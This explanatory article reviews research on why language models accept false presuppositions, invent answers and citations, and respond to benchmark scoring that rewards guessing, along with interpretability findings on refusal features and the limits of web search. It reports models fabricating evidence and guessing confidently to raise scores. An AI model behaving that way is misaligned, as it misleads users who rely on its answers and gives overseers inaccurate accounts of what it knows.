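A user can assert a false claim outright or take it for granted. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into prompts that assumed the claims to five different degrees. The table gives an invented example of each degree for the false claim that Sugeno won the Rosenblatt award in 2012.

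| Level | What the prompt does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks without assuming anything | "Did Michio Sugeno win the Rosenblatt award in 2012?" |
| Mild | Expresses a tentative belief | "I think Sugeno won the Rosenblatt award in 2012. Is that right?" |
| Unequivocal | Treats the claim as true and usually assumes that evidence exists | "Which records show that Sugeno won the 2012 Rosenblatt award?" |
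| Writing request | Asks for a text that supports the claim | "Write an article about Sugeno's 2012 Rosenblatt award." |
| Writing demand | Insists on evidence or citations as well | "Write a report on Sugeno's 2012 Rosenblatt award and cite your sources." |

The neutral question is easy to answer truthfully with "No, he won it in 2010." The unequivocal one calls for records, so a truthful answer has to reject the question before it can help. If the model starts with "The official list of recipients shows", it will probably go on to repeat the wrong year, because each new token depends on the text so far. The writing demand also requires citations for an event that never happened, so the model would have to invent them.

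Even with thinking on, the models failed to challenge between 26 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42 percent (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims across all levels, with GPT-5 Mini at 32 percent. For writing demands, the range was 37 to 70 percent. These failures include noncommittal answers. A model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions rather than accepting the claim, but the user still gets a misleading text. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims and found fabricated evidence in about 12 percent, nearly all in response to the two kinds of writing prompt.

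A model's confidence barely indicates whether a question has a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that five models answered naturally occurring questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the models' confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58 at separating the two kinds of question. Asking the models directly whether the question was sound raised the score to between 0.64 and 0.67 for four of them, which is still poor.

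Making a model more likely to reject false claims can make its other answers worse. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' test, turning thinking on raised the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B rejected from 54.7 to 67.2 percent, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8 to 69.8 percent. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly reports that weak checks for false premises make a model worse at answering questions in general.

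### Instructions to be brief

The other Phare experiment used questions based mainly on satirical news. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. One model answered that it was Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders. Le Jeune and colleagues put 876 such questions to each model. About half came with neutral instructions or none, and the rest came with an instruction to answer briefly or "in a few words".

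The instructions to be brief significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percent. The table compares this with the effect of confident wording.

| | Brevity had a significant effect | Brevity had no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence had a significant effect** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (0324 version) | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original) |
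| **Confidence had no significant effect** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

The Claude models resisted pressure from confident users but not demands for brevity, while Qwen 2.5 Max did the reverse.

Dora attributes the brevity effect to the length of a good correction. Suppose a user asks for the name of the first canine president of the United States. A made-up name takes one or two words, but a useful correction has to say that no dog has been president and perhaps explain where the story came from. A model limited to a few words must choose between a short false answer and a refusal that looks unhelpful.

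Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "There wasn't one" is only three words long. An instruction to use a few words probably also makes a bare name more likely than a sentence. A model that doesn't think before answering can recall relevant facts only in the answer itself, so a shorter answer gives it less chance to do so. None of the models in this edition of Phare thought before answering. The effect may be smaller in models that can think at length and still answer in a few words.

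Brevity instructions also shorten some models' answers more than others'. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that one such instruction shortened large models' answers by 60 percent, to a median of 78 tokens, but small models' answers by only 15 percent. This could help explain why GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect in Phare, though Claude 3.5 Haiku, also a small model, showed a clear one. A short answer is not a problem in itself, because the complete answer to a sound SimpleQA question is often just a name.

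A later edition of Phare added models that think before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that these models were better at debunking explicit false claims but had no statistical advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises. Berenstein gives no new figures on the effect of demanding brevity.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presented first on their own and then inside routine tasks. The task prompts specified the form of the output and discouraged extra commentary.

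| Model | Corrected on its own | Corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The drop for a single request is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten task prompts for each claim and report how many tries it took before a model let the claim pass, so they seem to count a claim as uncorrected if the model let it pass on any of the ten. If each prompt had the same independent chance of getting a claim past the model, a chance of about 21 percent would leave GPT-5.1 correcting only 10 percent of claims on all ten prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance per prompt would be about 4 percent.

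The models had usually corrected the same claims when the claims appeared alone, so they did not lack the knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words about as low a probability within a task as on their own. When they shifted its hidden states toward those that had accompanied corrections, it corrected 58.2 percent of the test cases where it had previously corrected nothing.

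## Why do models invent answers instead of saying they do not know?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the four researchers, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Although the model could have generated "I don't know" each time, pretraining makes an invented date likely. Post-training adds a tendency to decline to answer, but this seems to depend heavily on whether the name is familiar. Most benchmarks also give developers little reason to strengthen that tendency.

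### Errors from error-free text

Mistakes in the training data cause some fabrications, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows that a model would fabricate even if every sentence in the data were true. The paper compares generating valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, and proves that a model that is bad at judging must also be bad at generating.

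Start with all the plausible responses to a question and divide them into valid ones and errors. If the question asks for a birthday as a day and month, there are 364 errors and two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". Next, use the language model as a judge. If it gives a response a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors (1/364 here), count the response as judged valid, and otherwise as judged an error. Then test this judge on a mixture, with half the responses drawn from the true training text and half picked at random from the errors. For any model,

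err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are errors, err_judge is the share of the test mixture that the model misclassifies, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid responses and errors. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

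The factor of 2 arises with each of the two ways a model can misclassify a response. If the model classifies an error as valid, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. The other mistake is to give a valid response too low a probability. Suppose such responses make up 40 percent of the training text, and so 20 percent of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 40 percent of its output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because the valid responses below the threshold are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

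If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and text about birthdays always gives a date, the model has no basis for preferring any date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. Nothing in the output or the training text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, which is close to the true error rate of 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

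The bound allows a model to abstain. If the model always answered "I don't know" about this person, all of its output and none of the training text would lie above the threshold, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. But pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, which this model would no longer do. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its pretraining score, so a model flexible enough to learn the rescaling should end up with a small δ.

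According to Kalai and colleagues, adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. One reason is that people write it when they don't know a fact themselves, which is weak evidence of whether the model knows it.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday that was not in its training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

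Imagine a training set with 100 million statements of people's birthdays. In 20 million of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data, so the singleton rate, *sr*, is 20 percent. If questions come from the same source as the statements, about 20 percent will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. With *N* statements, the theorem guarantees with at least 99 percent probability that

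err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a calibrated model, this gives a minimum error rate of 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18 percent. A matching result shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1 percent, only about 2 points above that minimum. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to about 8 percent.

In the theorem, the facts a model saw once only indicate how many others are missing from its training data. The bound would still hold if the model memorised all 20 million of those birthdays. The percentage also weights each question by how often people ask it. Einstein's birthday might account for thousands of the questions, and models rarely get it wrong.

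The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, the questions resemble the training data, each fact has one fixed wording, and no birthday gives any clue to another. Kalai and colleagues expect more fabrication if the data contain errors or state facts in several ways. Without the last assumption, there would probably be less fabrication for most facts, since a name can hint at a nationality or a period and make a guess better than chance. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and Kearns that tested the link between one-off facts, calibration and fabrication, and say that it largely supports the theory.

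Invented references don't fit the one-off explanation well. Authors list a paper on their web pages and CVs, and other papers cite it, so its title usually appears many times. Yet models have been notorious for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Failures to recall a stored fact could also produce these errors.

### Why inventions read well

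The same reasoning explains why a fabricated answer is well written. Every document in the training data helps the model learn spelling, grammar and the usual form of a date or title. A particular birthday may appear in one document or none. The model therefore learns what an answer to almost any question should look like, but learns the facts for only some of them.

When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university and subject are right, but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from 2001. GPT-4o's answer reads like a real dissertation title and fits Kalai's field, but the exact title and year can't be inferred from the field and have to be looked up. DeepSeek and Llama gave other plausible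 titles and named Harvard and MIT as the university.

Word probabilities don't reveal a fabrication either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured the probability Qwen3-1.7B assigned to each token as it generated answers. The typical token had a probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily. In the five most confident fabrications, the typical token's probability was about 0.95, because an invented name is easy to continue once the model has begun it.

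A language model that writes fluently can produce a biography of someone it knows nothing about. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measured whether models recognise names, found that some models often declined to describe unfamiliar people while others always produced a confident biography. All these models write fluently, so the difference must have another cause, probably post-training.

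### How scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will, on average, get one right and 364 wrong, and score one point more than if it had answered "I don't know" every time.

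Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up details. Such scoring can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

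With a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer, such as the one Wei and colleagues describe, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

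| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Penalising errors is an old idea in school exams and in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice instead of leaving it to specialised tests of fabrication. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. If the prompt states the penalty, a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

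To show what is at stake for developers, they tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results with and without the safeguard. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
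| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. Stating the rules mattered mainly when there was no penalty. In that case, the prompt told the models never to abstain, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

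When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 always to answer, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent. If the gain came entirely from questions it had previously declined, it got about 27 percent of those right, compared with 55 percent of the questions it had chosen to answer. This means it had tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, though it could have answered some of them correctly.

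### Objections, and what has changed

Benchmarks reward guessing, but this incentive doesn't prove that they caused any particular model to guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed on much the same benchmarks in 2024, yet Claude left far more SimpleQA questions unattempted, so developers evidently have a good deal of freedom over how often their models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds another possible cause, which is that the reward models used in post-training give higher scores to long and confident answers.

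The same paper argues that developers cannot eliminate fabrication. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never fabricate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise responded "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that fabrication is avoidable because models can abstain, while perfect accuracy is impossible because some questions have no available answer. This is correct, but only shows that fabrication is avoidable in principle. The system Kalai and colleagues describe would be useless for most of what people ask, and a useful assistant has to give some uncertain answers and withhold others.

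The four models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering at all.

Small models do worse with the same kind of rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than a point with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which no consistent policy would produce.

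Moon also checked whether the models lacked a good estimate of their own chances of being correct. The prompt gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Whether they abstained depended on whether the wording offered abstention as an option, and hardly at all on the stakes. This is one of the largest effects of wording in these studies, and it concerns whether a model answers rather than what it answers.

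Training can more directly change how often a model admits it does not know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving "I don't know" a moderate reward in reinforcement learning reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Moon cites a study in which a model trained with an abstention option abstained every time, so developers need to choose the size of the reward carefully.

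Developers and testers have adopted part of the proposal. Kalai and colleagues point to a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same kind of score in its knowledge benchmark. Its version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, now gives no credit to work containing a material fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion. There is much less evidence that established benchmarks state a penalty in the prompt, the more original part of the proposal. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one in a test might still guess in everyday use.

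### The features behind "I can't answer"

Whether a model answers or declines depends partly on whether it recognises the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into features. Features are directions that each tend to become active for one kind of content.

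The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

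Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the answer by changing them while the model was running. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also decline to say where LeBron James was born. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined much less often. The unaltered model, when asked about a made-up player named Wilson Brown, replied that it lacked access to such details. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it gave a birth date of August 1, 1994.

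The features were found in the model before post-training, yet they controlled refusals that the model learned during post-training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably reuses an existing mechanism for recognising names. The changes they made to the hidden state were large, about twice its size. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

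Kazei notes that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and traced more of the steps. In that model, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Features for known entities and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer.

The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the familiar name had suppressed the "can't answer" features. Those features stayed active for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.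 However, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous for work on deep learning, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

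The known-entity features were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-entity features enough, the model declined to answer. The model probably answered originally because the name was familiar, and gave the most probable paper for someone in Karpathy's field. A name can appear in the training data thousands of times while a particular fact about the person appears once or never, so a mechanism that depends on recognizing the name will let the model answer questions about facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

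Naming the person in a question helps a model recall facts it has stored. But if it hasn't stored the fact, a famous name may make the model more likely to invent an answer than an obscure name would.

### Tests on later models

Work on newer models broadly supports the idea that answering and declining compete, but the details differ. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. For each question, it compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6 percent of the time.

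This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The models still leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the larger Qwen model to 41 percent for the smaller Gemma. The parts of the network that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, and the parts that favour abstaining act later and often fail to outweigh them. Amplifying the abstaining parts a thousandfold barely reduced unwarranted answers. A small separate classifier that took its input from the same parts of the network was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at choosing between answering and abstaining.

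In these models, answering seems to come first and the correction comes too late, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku declining is the default and recognizing the subject turns that default off. The models may differ, but the questions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, rather than questions about unknown people. Their questions may resemble the Karpathy case more than the Batkin case, in that the topic is familiar but the model has no answer.

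Kazei found another trigger in Qwen3-1.7B. The 784 test questions covered obscure facts from before the model's training ended and facts from afterward. The model declined 147 questions, all about later events, and nearly every question about later events named a recent year. It declined none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. A model like this has learned to decline when a question contains a recent date, rather than when it lacks the fact.

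When Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden state toward declining, the model began to refuse in nearly every case where it had answered wrongly. It completed only about a third of those refusals and went back to answering in the rest. Forcing the opening words of a refusal, without changing the hidden state, worked equally well. Kazei also looked for a feature specific to fabrication in this model and found none. That fits the view that a fabrication is an ordinary attempt at an answer in which the fact is missing.

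Detecting an unknown name may not be enough to make a model decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that perfectly separated invented places from real ones, but that direction made refusals less likely. When asked for the capital of the invented place "Norlandia", the model had about a 99 percent chance of starting its answer by copying the beginning of that name.

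These later tests all used open models, the largest with 35 billion weights. It is unknown whether the leading commercial models of 2026 work the same way.

### How often leading models invent answers

The latest independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

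That last definition can mislead, because a model that answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and the other 10 percent wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often its answers are false. Both measures can be calculated from the published numbers for two of the leading models (figures marked "about" are calculated and rounded).

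| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or no answer | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong among full attempts | about 7% | about 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, about 9 points above Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer false answers and had the highest net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. It led Claude by 8 points on that measure. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it got no more than about 48 percent of the questions right.

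A model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily useful. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights that presumably declined nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on that version, 44, with Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind.

The leading models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so their net scores were only slightly above zero. A year later the top score was 54, although the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Because the remaining questions are hard, the error rates on this test are probably higher than those for questions about well-known facts.

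## Does giving the model web search solve the problem?

Most chat assistants can now look up a fact instead of recalling it. If an assistant finds a page that lists the winners of the Rosenblatt award, it only has to copy Sugeno's name, whether or not the model's weights contain the fact.

For web search to help, several steps have to go right. The model has to recognise that it should search, write a query and get useful results. It then chooses pages, reads them, writes an answer and attaches citations. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong answer with good citations. If the query names the wrong award, for instance, the pages the model reads and cites will be about that award.

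Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these steps in real use in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. European law entitles people to a copy of their chat history, and 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek requested theirs and donated it. The histories contain 171,264 conversations, 84 percent of them from ChatGPT, and include the assistants' search queries, the results and the links they cited. The assistants searched in about 6 percent of exchanges overall, but the share rose over time.

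### Deciding whether to search

Amani and colleagues compared assistants by sending 1,000 of the ChatGPT prompts to one model from each company. The models were all released between February and May 2026. Half of the prompts had originally triggered a search. When a model chose to search, the researchers ran the prompt again with search turned off. A judge model scored the factual accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

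| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search off | Accuracy with search on | Accuracy on the prompts it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 4.36 |

Search made three of the models clearly more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the most, and its answers became slightly less accurate but more complete. The rows don't rank the models, because each model chose a different set of prompts to search for.

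The judge's scores are rough. In a sample of 30 answers, only 67 percent of its accuracy scores were within one point of the typical human score. Averages over hundreds of answers can still show a gain of half a point or more, but a slight bias in the judge could explain Claude's loss of 0.12.

Models scored highest on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, but those prompts may have been easier. The researchers never made a model search when it had chosen not to, so they can't tell how many of those answers a search would have improved. GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 prompts without searching, and some of those answers were probably confident fabrications of the kind a search prevents.

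The company's standing instructions also affect whether a model searches the web. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's. Changing the instructions made far less difference than changing the model, so most of the difference between the models comes from training. Users usually can't see the instructions or why the assistant did or didn't search.

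### Writing the query

People give assistants anything from a single word to a pasted email history, and the model has to turn it into search queries. In the donated conversations, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the model's queries had fewer than 10 to 15. These queries were still longer than the two to four terms people traditionally type into a search engine.

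The assistants also sent more than one query per prompt, with medians ranging from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several at once, while Claude sent one and read the results before writing the next. Over successive rounds, the queries became more specific, adding exact dates, places and names. For the Rosenblatt award, an assistant might start with "IEEE neural networks award 2010" and, after reading about the IEEE's prizes, search for "IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award 2010 recipient".

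The model now chooses the search terms, which is one reason users don't need to write in keywords. But it chooses them largely from what the user wrote. About 30 percent of the terms in first-round queries came from the latest message and 80 percent from the conversation history (the two overlap). Few terms came from the model's own knowledge, though that share grew in later rounds as the model interpreted the results.

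The first results may clarify a vague question by showing which award the user probably means. But if the model settles on one award too early, its later queries will only look for details of that award, and the mistake can be hard to notice. The model can also carry a user's false details into its queries. If the user wrongly said three messages earlier that Sugeno won in 2012, the query may include "2012". People tend to choose search terms that favor what they already believe, and an assistant that builds queries from their words could pass on that bias, although Amani and colleagues didn't measure this.

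### How style affects the search

Simpler systems search with the user's question exactly as written. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested how ordinary differences in style affect such systems. They rewrote 5,000 questions from each of four benchmarks to be less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. Two search programs that match text by meaning, Contriever and ModernBERT, looked for relevant passages. Nine downloadable models with 2 to 72 billion weights then answered using the top five passages.

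The table shows the relative drop in the models' accuracy after each kind of rewriting, using ModernBERT. For example, a 20 percent drop from 50 percent accuracy would leave 40 percent. PopQA contains questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and Natural Questions contains real Google queries.

| Change | Example | Drop on PopQA | Drop on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into Afrikaans and back | "What company is producing HMS Blankey?" | 33.9% | 26.6% |
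| Typing errors | "when did the japanese river otter ecome extinct" | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| Less readable | "which individuals have been cast in leading roles?" | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| Less formal | "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| More polite | "Would you be so kind as to share..." | 8.6% | 4.7% |

When models answered PopQA without search, changes to the questions lowered their accuracy by 10.8 percent on average, compared with 22.5 percent for the systems with search. Informal wording made almost no difference to the models without search, so most of the loss it caused in the systems with search must have come from the search itself. The passages with the answer were usually still found, but they ranked below the top five that the model read. Typing errors reduced how often Contriever found a passage containing the answer by 22 percent in the top five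 results, but by 12 percent in the top 100.

The largest drops involve more than style. In the first example, the translation changed the ship's name from HMS Blankney to "Blankey", so a search program would look for the wrong ship. Cao and colleagues had people check whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, but had them reject a name only if more than two characters had changed, so this error would have passed. The smaller effects of politeness and informality are better evidence about style, because those rewrites mostly leave the names alone.

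The style of a question should matter less with current assistants, since a model that writes its own search query will probably leave out phrases like "Hey, do you happen to know". But if the name in the question is wrong, the model may build on the error when it rewrites the question. Cao and colleagues tried a related remedy, searching with a hypothetical answer, which had removed the disadvantage of keywords in the Danish encyclopedia study. This improved retrieval a little for most of the rewritten questions, but made it 11 percent worse for the translated ones and 5 percent worse for the originals. Re-ranking the passages with a second program worked better, improving retrieval by 17 percent for rewritten questions and 7 percent for the originals.

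### When there are few good pages

Even a well-written query can only find what people have published. A data void is a search for which the results are few, unstable, or mostly unreliable or irrelevant. Some form during breaking news, before reporters have published anything. Others last because only believers write about the subject. For example, a search for "vril lizards droning process" leads to sites that promote a conspiracy theory about mythical parasitic lizards, since few other people have reason to use those words.

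Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries three times between October 2023 and September 2024. They took the queries from social media posts that told people to search for something. Google sometimes puts a warning above poor results. About 1 percent of the queries triggered one, nearly always to say that the results didn't match the query well. The warning about unreliable results appeared for only 301 queries in the first round and for none in the last, although the quality of the sites had barely changed, so Google may have dropped that warning.

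The researchers trained a model to recognise result pages like those that had received this warning. It classified between 0.44 and 1.16 percent of all result pages as low-quality data voids, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 queries. A simpler rule based on the average quality of the sites gave similar numbers. Typical searches probably lead to data voids less often, because these queries came from posts steering people toward particular content.

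In a data void, a search engine shows a list of poor pages, usually without a warning. The searcher can at least see that the sites are unfamiliar or that none of them answers the question. An assistant turns the same pages into a paragraph that reads like any other answer, unless it comments on their quality. The assistant also has fewer pages to compare. In the donated conversations, the average number of results per query ranged from 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT.

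Narrowing a query may make the problem worse, because fewer pages match it. Robertson and colleagues found that long queries were the most likely to trigger Google's warning about poor matches, and assistants write longer queries than people do. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads assistants into data voids more often.

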